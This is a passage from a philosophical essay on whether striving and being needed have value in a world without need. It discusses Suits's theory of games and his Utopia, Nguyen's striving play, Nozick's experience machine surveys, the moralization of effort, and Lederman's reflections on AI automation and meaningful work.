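| Restricted View | Reaching the right sort of goal | Yes, or the person must have chosen it in the right way | Yes |
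| Hurka | Reaching goals one had good grounds for expecting to reach | No, though he might exclude evil ones | Yes |
| Dunkle | Doing what others would need great effort to do | No | Yes |
| Hirji | Using a capacity close to its limit | No, but some capacities require a good product | Not always |

Bradford's theory most clearly supports the unconditional reading, on which striving is good whatever the goal. Keller's theory also applies to any goal, but people benefit only if they succeed, so it supports the value of achievement more than the value of striving. The Restricted View is closest to the conditional reading. Hirji's theory is somewhere in between, since a poet has to write good poems to fulfil her talent, but a climber doesn't need any reason to be on the summit. Dunkle's theory doesn't support either reading very well, because it implies that people can get the full value of an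 achievement without striving.

None of these theories requires that anyone need the result. If the gardener grows splendid tomatoes and puts them all on the compost heap, Bradford would say her work is still just as good for her, and Hirji could agree as long as it tests her skill. Someone who thinks the gardener would be better off if her neighbours were hungry for the tomatoes must appeal to something other than her effort, skill or success.

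## Games and other struggles that meet no need

Games let us see whether people will strive for a goal that neither they nor anyone else needs to reach. A gardener who insists on growing tomatoes she could have had delivered, then composts the whole crop, is doing something very similar, but games are much more common. People spent over $109 billion on video games alone in 2017, as Hurka notes in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019).

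### What a game is

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) and defended his definition at length in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The book is a dialogue in which the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked, explains why he was right to play.

The definition starts with a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is to get the ball in the hole, and in a race, to cross the line before the others. Suits calls this the "prelusory" goal, from the Latin for game. A runner can reach it without winning if she cuts across the infield.

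A game also needs rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching its goal. Golfers can't drop the ball into the hole by hand, for example, and boxers can't shoot an opponent to keep him down for a count of ten. There is no game if the rules allow everything, but nobody can play if they forbid too much, such as by making runners stay on a track that never reaches the finish line.

The last part is the player's attitude. Hurka points out in *Games and the Good*, written with Tasioulas, that a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, even though his method is inefficient. A golfer accepts the rule against carrying the ball because she wants to play golf, and golf requires that rule. In Suits's short version, "playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

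Suits illustrates this attitude with two travellers going from A to C. The first wants to hear a concert at C. The quickest route goes through B, which is safe, and he is annoyed to learn that a rule forbids going that way. He asks the second traveller to sign a petition against the rule. She refuses because they are in a race, which he has entered by mistake. She wants to reach C before a rival does and without going through B, but she doesn't particularly want to be there.

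By this definition, the gardener is playing a game if she turns down the delivered tomatoes because she wants to grow tomatoes herself, but not if she turns them down because they have no taste.

Tasioulas objects that the definition is too broad. Courts try to prevent crime, but they rule out some effective methods, such as punishing innocent people. According to Ridge, Tasioulas thinks that courts accept these limits in order to punish justly, so Suits would have to say that judges are playing a game. Suits has a good answer. He says that outside games, people usually rule out an efficient method because it would do some further harm, as when countries at war decide not to use nuclear weapons. Judges refuse to punish innocent people because it would be wrong, not because they want to make preventing crime more challenging.

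A player can also have other motives. A professional who plays golf only for money still accepts the rules in order to play, so she is playing golf. Playing a game therefore doesn't show that someone values striving for its own sake.

Suits thinks people play because ordinary life doesn't let them use all their abilities. Someone who likes racing can run for a bus, but only when they are late. If they leave home late on purpose so they have to run, they have invented a game.

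### The argument from utopia

The Grasshopper argues that sensible people are trying to make good sense unnecessary. They give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must do so to get something better, such as survival. They also try to reduce the number of such sacrifices, ideally to zero. Suits compares this to preventive medicine, which would be unnecessary if it succeeded completely.

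In Suits's Utopia, people have reached this ideal. They can get any object by thinking of it, and computers hold all possible knowledge. Psychological troubles have disappeared too, so everyone has plenty of love and approval. Suits argues that most of the activities people now find worthwhile would be pointless there. Nobody would need to work or do research, and there would be no wrongs to put right. He thinks art depends on people's hopes and frustrations, so even artists would have little to depict. Games would survive because people can create obstacles whenever they want them.

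Suits describes two people who tire of Utopia's pleasures. John Striver wants to work, so he takes up carpentry and builds houses, even though he could have one instantly. William Seeker wants to discover the truth, so he works on scientific problems that the computers solved long ago. He won't look up the answers, just as someone doing a crossword won't turn to the solution. Suits concludes that both men are playing games, because they accept an unnecessary obstacle for the sake of the activity it makes possible.

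These examples make his conclusion less strange than it sounds. Almost any kind of work could become a game, so he isn't predicting that everyone in Utopia would play chess all day. But because his idea of a game is so broad, he is also claiming less when he says that only games would be left.

Suits also thinks that playing games is the highest good, but his argument shows that games don't depend on need, not that they are better than activities that do. Korsgaard's mink coat example suggests that people can value something for its own sake and still value it only if it is useful. A doctor's work might be valuable in that way in our world, even though it would be pointless in Utopia, where nobody would be ill. Hurka also rejects the claim that games are the highest good, because he thinks many other things are about as valuable.

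*Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) rejects as obviously false the claim that people in Utopia would inevitably play games, but considers it defensible to claim that they could. Some people might be happy listening to music and seeing their friends, neither of which requires an obstacle. Ridge draws a similarly modest conclusion, that games are an unusually "resilient" source of value because they would still be worth playing if scarcity disappeared.

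Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that we can't imagine the culture of people who had never needed anything, so we can't know what their games would be like and have no reason to think that playing them would be the ideal life. This is a serious problem for Suits's claim about the ideal life, but less of one for Ridge, who only has to show that the good things we find in our own games don't depend on scarcity.

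The Grasshopper ends his argument with a troubling vision in which the Strivers and Seekers come to feel that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only playing games. So they convince themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones machines provide, and that old scientific problems need solving again. They persuade other people, turn them against the computers, and finally ban the computers. Eventually everybody believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. If someone could convince them that they had been playing games all along, they would feel that their lives had amounted to nothing.

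Suits invented the people in this vision, and we don't know whether real people would react as they do, so it doesn't show that people value striving only when they believe somebody needs the result. Many people already devote themselves to games without being ashamed of it. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits imagines a racing driver who runs over a child rather than leave the track and be disqualified. What the driver does is terrible, but Suits argues that he is still playing a game, so a game can be the most important thing in someone's life. Suits compares telling such a person that motor racing is just a game to telling Beethoven that his quartets are just music.

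Even so, a racing driver has fans, rivals and a salary. John Striver has none of these, and nobody will live in his house except to humour him. He might enjoy carpentry as a hobby but find it unbearable as his life's work.

### Wanting to win and wanting to struggle

Anyone who strives for the sake of striving has to care about a goal that isn't their real reason for acting. A tennis player who wants a hard-fought match, for example, also has to want to win each point, because she can't have that kind of match if she doesn't care where the ball lands. But if winning points were all she wanted, she would have no reason to prefer a strong opponent to a weak one.

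In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster finds this structure in Friedrich Nietzsche's "will to power", which he interprets as a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some other goal, not as a desire to dominate people. Nobody could have only this desire, since people who aren't trying to do anything meet no resistance. The desire also can't stay satisfied for long. A climber satisfies it by reaching the summit, but then she has no resistance left to overcome and has to find a harder mountain.

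On this interpretation, difficulty is part of what people want, not just something they put up with to get it. Ridge mentions that Paul Katsafanas, who also draws on Nietzsche, goes further and thinks that a drive to overcome obstacles is part of what makes someone an agent. That is hard to believe of everyday actions, since people who turn on a tap to fill a glass don't seem to want the tap to be hard to turn.

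In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), C. Thi Nguyen explains how players can care about a goal that isn't their real reason for playing. He distinguishes "achievement play", in which people play to win or to get what winning brings, from "striving play", in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player really tries to win, but gives up the goal when the game is over. Nguyen makes the same distinction in his book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020).

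Nguyen and his wife once took up racquetball. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he mainly wanted to win, he should accept. But he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make their matches one-sided and spoil them for both.

His other evidence comes from what he calls "stupid games", which are fun only if people try to win, but most fun when they fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the best moment is when they all fall on top of each other. This wouldn't be funny if they fell on purpose, and players who cared only about winning would miss the point of the game.

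On Reginster's reading, Nietzsche wants to overcome resistance, not just face it. Nguyen's striving players are different, since people playing Twister can get everything they want from the game without overcoming anything. This makes their play a better example of valuing striving whether or not it succeeds.

Many philosophers accept the "guise of the good", the view that people pursue only what they see as good in some way. Michael Ridge suggests in a talk (*Keynote 4, Michael Ridge*) that striving play is hard to reconcile with this view, because players pursue an end that they don't consider valuable. A defender could answer that players see something good in pursuing it. This seems true, but it would still mean that people can pursue an end wholeheartedly without seeing anything good in the end itself.

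Nguyen warns that striving play isn't always play for its own sake. He took up racquetball for his health as well as for enjoyment. Someone who runs marathons only to stay healthy wants the struggle more than the finish line, but values it only as a means. To show that players value struggling for itself, we would also have to show that they aren't doing it for their health, for fun or for company.

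It may also be easier to adopt a goal for an hour than for years. During a match, having an opponent and a score helps Nguyen keep caring about the next point. John Striver has to keep caring about his house through months of sawing, while knowing he could have a better one whenever he liked. Amateurs who spend years building model railways seem to manage this, but people who could do it for an afternoon might not be able to organise their lives around it.

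### Achievement or play

Suppose someone wins a difficult game of chess and enjoys it. Hurka and Tasioulas agree that both the achievement and the play can be good in themselves, but disagree about which is more fundamental.

Hurka thinks that games are good mainly because they are difficult, and he considers games like rock, paper, scissors poor because they are too easy. He bases his account of difficulty on how many smaller goals a player has to reach on the way to a larger one. Suppose a plan in chess has one main goal, two goals that lead to it, and two more that lead to each of those. Hurka gives each goal one unit of value, plus one for every goal below it that serves as a means to it. The four lowest goals are worth 1 each, the two middle ones 3 each, and the main goal 7, for a total of 17, while seven unrelated goals would total only 7.

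The numbers are only illustrative, but they explain why a complicated plan in chess might be worth more than a string of easy tasks. They don't explain the value of physical effort. Hurka admits he isn't sure why people admire brute strength in weightlifting but not the ability to eat a huge number of pies.

He adds that it is good to love something good for the quality that makes it good. So amateurs who play golf because it is difficult gain something that a professional who plays only for money does not. But loving difficulty is good only if difficulty itself is good.

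In his half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas argues that play is a more basic value than achievement. Pensioners at a weekly bingo game and children playing blind man's buff aren't achieving much, but their games still seem worthwhile. He suspects Hurka of defending games in the spirit of the work ethic. He thinks that when achievement in a game is good, this is usually because the game is already good as play.

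Hurka can accept the point about bingo, since he defends only difficult games. The case of Joe, who spends his life counting blades of grass, is more important. Tasioulas suggests that Joe's counting would seem more worthwhile if he did it for fun, for no more than a week a year, and with other people. This is plausible, but fun and company would improve almost any activity.

Hurka also has a better answer to the example of Joe than Tasioulas allows. Hurka suggests that achievements have little value if they only repeat the same kind of small task, as counting grass does. To refute him, Tasioulas would need an example of someone who joylessly masters a pointless activity as intricate as chess, and it is much less obvious that such a person would have achieved nothing of value.

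Ridge defines play as unscripted activity that people do for the fun of it. He thinks the fun is sometimes what makes an achievement in a game worth having, but that other things can also make an achievement valuable and so improve the play. When a player wins a chess game with a beautiful combination of moves, for example, he thinks the beauty helps to make the win a valuable achievement, and her play is better because she is enjoying something valuable. A jaded footballer who plays only for his salary isn't playing in Ridge's sense, but he can still achieve something fine on the pitch.

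Ridge also points out that keen players rarely say they play to achieve things, and are more likely to say they enjoy a challenge. A chess player who wants an absorbing challenge can lose and still have had a good reason to play, whereas losing would defeat her purpose if she played to achieve something. So Ridge's account allows for valuing striving that fails, though he agrees with Tasioulas that difficulty alone isn't enough.

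As an example of difficulty with nothing else to recommend it, Ridge discusses a man who grew his fingernails for 66 years and held the record for the longest, at over 900 centimetres. They left him in constant pain and unable to open his left hand. Ridge agrees that the man showed great perseverance and that perseverance is a virtue, but he thinks the value was in the man's character, not in growing the nails.

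By contrast, von Kriegstein thinks effort can be admirable even when the goal is trivial, as when an amateur athlete tries to beat a personal best. His example doesn't settle the matter, because amateur athletics is usually healthy and enjoyable, and Ridge would say this is what makes the effort worthwhile.

Nguyen finds much of the value of games in aesthetic experience. Spectators can see that a chess move is elegant, but only the player feels how well her abilities fit a problem she is just able to solve. In *Defending Games*, his reply to critics, he argues that the value of achievement can't explain everything people do in games. Hurka (2021) agrees that these aesthetic experiences are worth having but doubts that they account for as much of the value of games as Nguyen claims.

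Either view can explain why Nguyen might refuse the racquetball lessons. The lessons would spoil the experience of an even match, and they would also make beating his wife easier and so less of an achievement. Twister is harder for Hurka to explain, because people play it hoping to fail. Nguyen has more trouble explaining why players would mind learning that an opponent had let them win, since the match felt just as good at the time. He could say that they valued the real fit between their abilities and the challenge, but that would mean they valued more than an experience.

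### Do games borrow their appeal from need?

Ridge describes the philosopher Scott Kretchmar's theory of where games came from. Hunter-gatherers evolved to solve problems because they had to find food. When people became better at meeting their needs, they had more free time and invented games to make play more interesting. If Kretchmar is right, people enjoy games because they enjoy using abilities that once kept their ancestors alive.

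Suits emphasises how little games resemble useful work. A good golf swing is useless for anything but golf, and he thinks chess has no more in common with military strategy than golf has with chopping wood. In his view, games create new abilities. But he accepts that parts of ball games resemble ordinary activities such as running, throwing and hitting things. People could have inherited a liking for hitting targets without inheriting a liking for golf.

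Even if games get their appeal in this way, people don't need to be hungry to enjoy them. A taste for sweetness probably helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, but people also enjoy sugar-free sweets. In Kretchmar's story, games appeared when need became less pressing, so the taste for solving problems had already outlasted some of the need for it. But his story is a guess about prehistory, and it can't show how long the taste would last if people never had to solve a practical problem.

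Games might also depend on need by offering a break from it. Elsewhere, Suits defines play as using time or energy on an activity for its own sake when people would normally use it for something practical. Ridge notes that by this definition nobody in Utopia could play, because they would have no practical purposes to take a break from. He finds this highly counterintuitive, and it does seem odd to say that children in Utopia couldn't play. But office workers may love their Saturday football partly because it isn't work, and they might love it less if they never had to work.

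Many players also want to be admired. Suits describes a private game called Sweat-Bead, which he adapted from one of Kierkegaard's. When a certain university official was angry, a bead of sweat would roll down his nose. Suits's goal was to produce three beads within fifteen minutes without threatening or insulting him. Sweat-Bead is a game by Suits's definition but not a sport, because he thinks a sport needs a wide following and people to teach it, criticise it and keep its records. An athlete may train for years because thousands of people care about her sport, but probably nobody would train that long for Sweat-Bead.

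Admiration can't be the whole explanation, because people do crosswords alone and throw them away. But crosswords are fun, like other hobbies, so they count against the survival reading much more than against the psychological reading.

Games also raise a problem for the conditional reading. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, so on this reading a round of golf would seem to have no value as striving. Tasioulas and Ridge avoid this conclusion by letting fun or beauty make the effort worthwhile. But most people choose games they find fun or beautiful, so nearly every game would then count as worthwhile.

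## Earning, deserving and being needed

When a woman says her house means more to her because she earned it, she may mean that she got it through her own actions, that she deserves it, or that she got it by doing something other people needed. All three may be true of a nurse who has paid off her mortgage, but they don't always occur together. A burglar who buys a house with stolen money got it through his own actions but doesn't deserve it. A farmer who loses a carefully tended crop to hail deserved a harvest she didn't get. Hospitals may badly need a man with a rare blood type, though he did nothing to acquire it.

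### The experience machine and the result machine

In Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a woman floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes, giving her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. While in the tank, she thinks it is really happening. Every two years she comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them.

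Nozick expects most people to refuse and suggests three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

None of these reasons has to involve effort. People could insist on real things and still be glad to get them all without working for them. The passenger who flies to the top of Everest really is on the summit, and the tomatoes on the gardener's doorstep are real tomatoes.

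Nozick's result machine bears more directly on earning than his experience machine does. He imagines adding other machines to supply whatever the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns people into the sort of person they would like to be, and the result machine produces in the world any result they would have produced themselves. It wouldn't give a mediocre composer a great symphony unless the transformation machine had first made him a great composer.

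The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* combines three imaginary machines. One turns a woman into a brilliant doctor at the touch of a button, the result machine produces her cure for the common cold, and the experience machine makes her feel that she discovered it through her own research. Her talent and the cure are real, but she never did the research. Nozick says the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us".

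Someone who shares his reaction wants to produce the result themselves, which is different from wanting to struggle for it. If the doctor had noticed the cure by chance in a mouldy dish, she would still have discovered it, with hardly any effort. Her wish to be the one who discovers it looks less attractive when other people are waiting for the result, as they were when the researcher made her own work harder and so cured cancer years late.

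### Who refuses the machine?

Nozick guessed at what people would choose, and several philosophers have since tested his guess. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers gave the original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine that a Mr Smith tells them they have been living in an experience machine by mistake. They can either stay and forget the conversation or return to their real lives. One group learned nothing about those lives. Another heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

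Weijers then tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger named Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose to live in one or the other for good, and he won't remember the choice. Weijers asked roughly 80 students which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reused the story with 81 people but made Boris equally happy either way.

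Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's experience machine scenario with one about a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world.

| Choice | Share who chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Short version of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
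| Experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
| Leave the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Leave the machine for Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Leave the machine for prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | about 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 90% |

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. He argues that if people stay in reality because they are already there, their refusal to plug in isn't evidence that they value reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions people's dislike of risk.

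The bias seems to explain some of the refusals but not all of them. In Weijers's survey, 84% chose reality when they started there, and in De Brigard's, 54% chose it when they started in the machine. Taken at face value, these results average 69%, with the starting point moving people about 15 percentage points in either direction. If people only wanted to stay put, far fewer than half of De Brigard's students should have left the machine. This comparison is very rough, because De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. Weijers also warns that the two samples may have differed in other ways.

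The prison version is a poor test because someone can value reality and still not want to go to jail for it. Even so, people often quote its 13% on its own.

Weijers also measured the effect of the starting point more directly. In an earlier survey, 48% thought Boris should connect when he was offered a place in a machine, and 60% thought so when he had already spent half his life in one. Even this 12-point difference may overstate the bias, because the second story also says that Boris's best times were in the machine, which is a good reason to choose it. Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that leaving the machine in De Brigard's story means losing everyone you know. People who stay for that reason are holding on to something they value rather than showing a bias towards the familiar.

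Other students refused Nozick's machine because they misunderstood his story. About a third of those who turned it down gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break.

In Rowland's version, Boris loses no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. Rowland's survey therefore shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but not how much they think it is worth. The original version is more informative about that, because about 45% wanted Boris to choose reality even though he would be much happier in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that people in Rowland's survey couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This problem is less serious, because Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality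 said it made no difference.

All these surveys are about experience, and none tests the result machine. The closest test is another pill that Hindriks and Douven offered, which improves people's abilities and which about 89% were willing to take. Few people seem to insist on earning their abilities through practice, although they might want the abilities in order to do things for themselves. A better test would give Boris a choice between composing a symphony and having a machine produce the same symphony, with everyone equally happy either way. If most people thought he should compose it himself, they would be valuing authorship. Adding a third option, in which he composes it without effort, could show whether they valued effort too.

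### Deserving it

People give credit for effort even when it produces nothing. In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Jared Celniker, Azim Shariff and colleagues report eight studies with 5,502 people. One of their examples is a medical scribe whose hospital buys software that does his job just as well. His contract guarantees his pay whether he works or not, so he can go home or keep doing work that the software has made pointless. Participants thought better of his moral character if he kept working.

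The same pattern appeared in judgements about exercise and charity fundraising, and in versions of the research in South Korea and France. People also rewarded effort with money. Celniker and colleagues think this makes sense as a rule of thumb for choosing whom to cooperate with, because someone who works hard when he could get away with doing nothing will probably not let his partners down. In some of the studies, people choosing a partner preferred the person who made more effort.

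If this is right, people admire the scribe for what his effort reveals about him. The typing itself might have no value, just as growing record-length fingernails has none on Ridge's view. Researchers could test this by first giving people strong evidence that two scribes are equally reliable, then telling them that only one kept typing. If people still thought more of the one who kept typing, the effort would seem to matter to them apart from what it reveals. Or they might just be applying a useful rule where it no longer helps, as Crisp's hunters might go on admiring climbers.

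These judgements also do not show that the work was good for the scribe. A person can admire him for staying and still think he would have had a better year at home with his children.

Deserving praise is also different from deserving possessions. People care whether their neighbour deserves her house partly because houses are scarce, and if she got hers for nothing, somebody else probably paid for it. In a post-scarcity society, she could have a house without anyone asking whether she deserved it, but she might still want to deserve admiration, and being given a house wouldn't make her deserve it.

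If people went on treating effort as a sign of good character, they might feel they had to keep up pointless work to be thought decent. Hospital scribes, for example, might all keep typing notes that software was already writing, because anyone who stopped would look lazy. Each would be working out of fear of what the others would think, but an outsider might conclude that they loved striving for its own sake.

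### Producing for others

The scribe's work would look different if a patient depended on it. Karl Marx wrote about this kind of work in his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill. He thought that in ordinary exchange, producers treat each other's needs only as a means. A baker cares that the shoemaker is hungry because a hungry shoemaker will trade a pair of shoes for bread.

Marx then supposes that people produced "as human beings". The baker would enjoy expressing his character in his work and seeing it in the finished loaf. When the shoemaker ate the loaf, the baker would enjoy knowing that he had met a human need. The shoemaker would come to see the baker as a necessary part of himself, so the baker would feel confirmed in the shoemaker's thoughts and love. In all this, the baker would fulfil his nature, which Marx considers communal.

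If the gardener composts her crop, she can get only the first of these goods, the pleasure of expressing herself. The others require somebody to eat the tomatoes, but Marx's description doesn't require that the person would otherwise go hungry. If a neighbour eats her tomatoes instead of the delivered ones, she has met a need without being indispensable. The Rohingya refugees who chose to count neighbours for no pay weren't indispensable either, since plenty of other people in the camp could have done the counting.

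Philosophers disagree about whether Marx thought free people would need to be needed. In Leiter Reports' *On dreading the AI future*, Brian Leiter argues that Marx's ideal, early and late, was work that people do because they want to, for aesthetic or other reasons, and not because material needs force them to. On that view, it would be fine if AI made it unnecessary to work for others, and what matters is who controls the machines. Harvey Lederman replied that Marx's notes on Mill plainly describe meeting other people's needs. Leiter accepted that the notes owe a lot to Hegel, but he finds the view in them implausible and thinks it plays no significant role in Marx's later work. The two readings are partly compatible, since a baker could be free to stop baking whenever he liked and still enjoy baking more because it feeds a hungry shoemaker.

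Thaddeus Metz, who writes on meaning in life, makes a stricter demand. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Hammerton says that people whose efforts were entirely redundant could not meet this condition. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

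But redundant work can still produce value. Suppose two surgeons are on duty and either could remove a patient's appendix. The one who operates saves the patient, even though the other would have done it. If Metz requires only that people produce value, a doctor could still live meaningfully alongside machines that could have treated her patients. To deny this, he would have to require that the world would have been worse without her. That seems too strict, because a surgeon's work would then become less meaningful whenever her hospital hired a good colleague.

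Being redundant is worse for the surgeon when the machine is better than she is. She could then keep producing value only by giving patients worse treatment than they could have had. No decent surgeon would want that, so she would stop operating, and Metz's condition would count against her life. But the condition doesn't require that patients need her. A painter can produce something of value that nobody needs, so Metz's view more directly supports the importance of contributing than the importance of being needed.

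### What Lederman would grieve for

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Lederman describes the fits of dread he has had since ChatGPT's release. He asks whether they are a response to a real loss and considers two goods that automation could take away.

Lederman loved the polar explorers as a child, and he grew up thinking that a life could go well by finding something out. If machines make all the discoveries first, there will be none left for people. He now thinks this would matter less than it seems, because discoveries matter for the joy they give the discoverer, the understanding they bring, or the real problems they solve. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone any worse, since he still saved all those people.

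The example does show that being first isn't very important, but not that discovering something is no better than being told it, because Fleming found penicillin for himself in both versions. If the alien had left him instructions, he could have saved just as many lives, but most of us would think he had achieved less. Lederman could answer that Fleming's life would have been just as good. But when someone has saved millions of lives, it is hard to notice whether a smaller good is missing from his own. A useless theorem would be a better test, since a mathematician who proves one would get little from it except the proof, the understanding and perhaps some joy.

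The other good is service, which Lederman defines as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He considers service, unlike discovery, good in itself for nurses, bankers and anyone else whose work helps people. He therefore accepts that a post-instrumental society would lose something good in itself, but denies that it would be worse overall. He points out that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that many of them say so. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post defending the life of "lying flat", in which he did as he pleased and read philosophy. The post became hugely popular with overworked young people in China. Lederman also thinks that love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for the loss of service.

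He says little about how to weigh these goods against each other. People already have friends and art alongside needed work, so these would make up for losing that work only if they became much more plentiful or much better. They probably would if people had all day for them and no disease. But someone who thinks being useful is what gives life its point won't accept any amount of friendship or art as a substitute.

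Lederman describes what remains as grief, and compares it to how people feel about the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have words for each stage in preparing a chestnut, and names for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. Young people no longer speak the dialects, and they drive up too fast to name the places they pass. Old people are sad about this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

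He suspects that his own feelings come from a culture that made work central to who people are, and expects later generations not to share them. The replies under his essay suggest that people alive now also differ a great deal. One reader, retired for four years, wrote that he watched films, played video games, looked for no meaning in his life and was happy. Another, worried about his father's forced retirement, felt that he might as well die if he could never work again.

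Still, something is lost when a dialect's words for chestnuts disappear, even if children who never learned them don't miss them. Likewise, if people born into a post-instrumental society didn't miss being useful, that would show that they weren't suffering, but not that they had lost nothing.

### Is it narcissistic to want to be needed?

Lederman is harshest on people who think the end of needed work would be a loss overall. "What stranger narcissism could there be", he asks, than to lament the end of other people's suffering because it takes away your chance to be a hero?

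He is clearly right about some cases. A doctor who hoped for an epidemic so that she could be useful would be a bad doctor. We normally help people so that they will no longer need help, and someone who wanted the need to continue would care more about helping than about the people she helped. This is why it would be monstrous to turn down a cure for cancer from the result machine.

But people can regret that something is over without wanting it back. Parents spend years teaching a child to dress herself, and may feel a pang on the first morning she doesn't ask for help. It would be narcissistic to hide her shoes so that she still needed their help, but feeling the pang while being proud of her is part of loving her. Lederman can agree, because he defends this kind of grief. His charge has to be against the pessimist who goes further and says that the world would be worse.

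That pessimist has a better reply than he allows. If being needed is good for people, everyone would lose something good, including those who are now ill or poor, who also have friends and children to look after. A patient may hate depending on nurses all day partly because she can't do anything for anyone in return. Regretting a loss that everyone would share isn't narcissistic, even though the pessimist would share it too.

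This shows that the pessimist isn't being narcissistic, but it doesn't show that she is right. Whether the loss could outweigh the gain can be tested by asking the people who would have to bear the need. Hardly anyone with cancer would agree to keep it so that a surgeon's life could have more meaning, or even so that everyone, including the patient, could go on being useful to somebody. So Lederman's conclusion holds for serious suffering.

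It is also unclear whether helpers would lose anything if nobody needed help. Helping may be like keeping a promise, which is good to do, though someone who has never made a promise hasn't missed out by never keeping one. In that case, helping is good when somebody needs it, and nothing is missing when nobody does. But helping may be more like friendship. Someone who has never had a friend has missed something, even if he doesn't know it, and a life without helping would be poorer in the same way. Lederman assumes that helping is like friendship when he says that everyone should agree some value would be lost. The conditional reading of striving is compatible with both views.

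The pessimist has a stronger case when the needs are small. Nobody suffers much from needing a lift to the station, a second opinion on a letter or help with a heavy sofa, and people often grow closer through such favours. A world that had cured cancer but where friends still carried each other's sofas might be better than one in which machines had taken over both. Lederman himself comes close to saying this. He thinks that in everyday care, the value of helping each other might outweigh a robot's better performance, though that would depend on what the person being helped wanted. A man recovering from a hip operation may care very much who visits him, even if he doesn't mind who operated.

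## Why descriptions of paradise feel flat

Writers fill heaven and utopia with everything people say they want, yet these places sound dull, and few readers would like to live there. Someone who thinks a world without need would lack something can cite this reaction. If readers are put off because nobody there has to strive, their reaction is evidence that people value striving for its own sake. But paradise could sound dull for several other reasons, most of which have nothing to do with striving.

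### James, Orwell and Schopenhauer

In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), William James recalls visiting Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State that offered lectures and wholesome entertainment. It had a college, a choir of 700, every kind of sport, and soda fountains that ran constantly. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day out of curiosity and was so charmed that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to catch himself saying "Ouf! What a relief!" The place now seemed tame and second-rate to him, and he longed for "something primordial and savage". His first explanation was that Chautauqua had no struggle or danger. People there had already won the battle for civilisation and were just enjoying the results.

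George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), complained in "Can Socialists Be Happy?" that all attempts to describe permanent happiness had failed. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, poverty or disease, but Orwell doubted that anyone actually wanted to live in it. He found the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, who never quarrel, dreary. He noted that preachers can terrify a congregation with hell but fall back on words like "bliss" when they describe heaven. The Cratchits' happiness in *A Christmas Carol* did convince him, because they are poor and for once have enough to eat.

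In "On the Sufferings of the World", from *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, Schopenhauer imagines a land where every wish comes true at once, everyone finds a partner without difficulty and, in the translation in *Selected Readings on Suffering and the Wisdom of Life*, turkeys fly around ready-roasted. He thinks some people there would die of boredom or hang themselves, and others would fight and kill each other, until they suffered more than they do now.

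Only James had visited the paradise he complained about, and he enjoyed it while he was there. Orwell was judging books, and Schopenhauer was guessing. Even James's relief at leaving is hard to interpret, since people are often glad to get home from a holiday they liked.

### Karnofsky's survey

James and Orwell may have been harder to please than most people. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports trying to find out which utopias appeal to ordinary people. He collected descriptions, mostly from fiction, and found many old and unattractive. He took the most appealing, added some he had written himself, and asked several hundred people to rate them through Positly, an online survey service.

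Every description averaged below 4 on a five-point scale. The most popular one described a world where people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and where everyone can afford whatever they want. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents were on the political left. A utopia he had written around the government scored very low.

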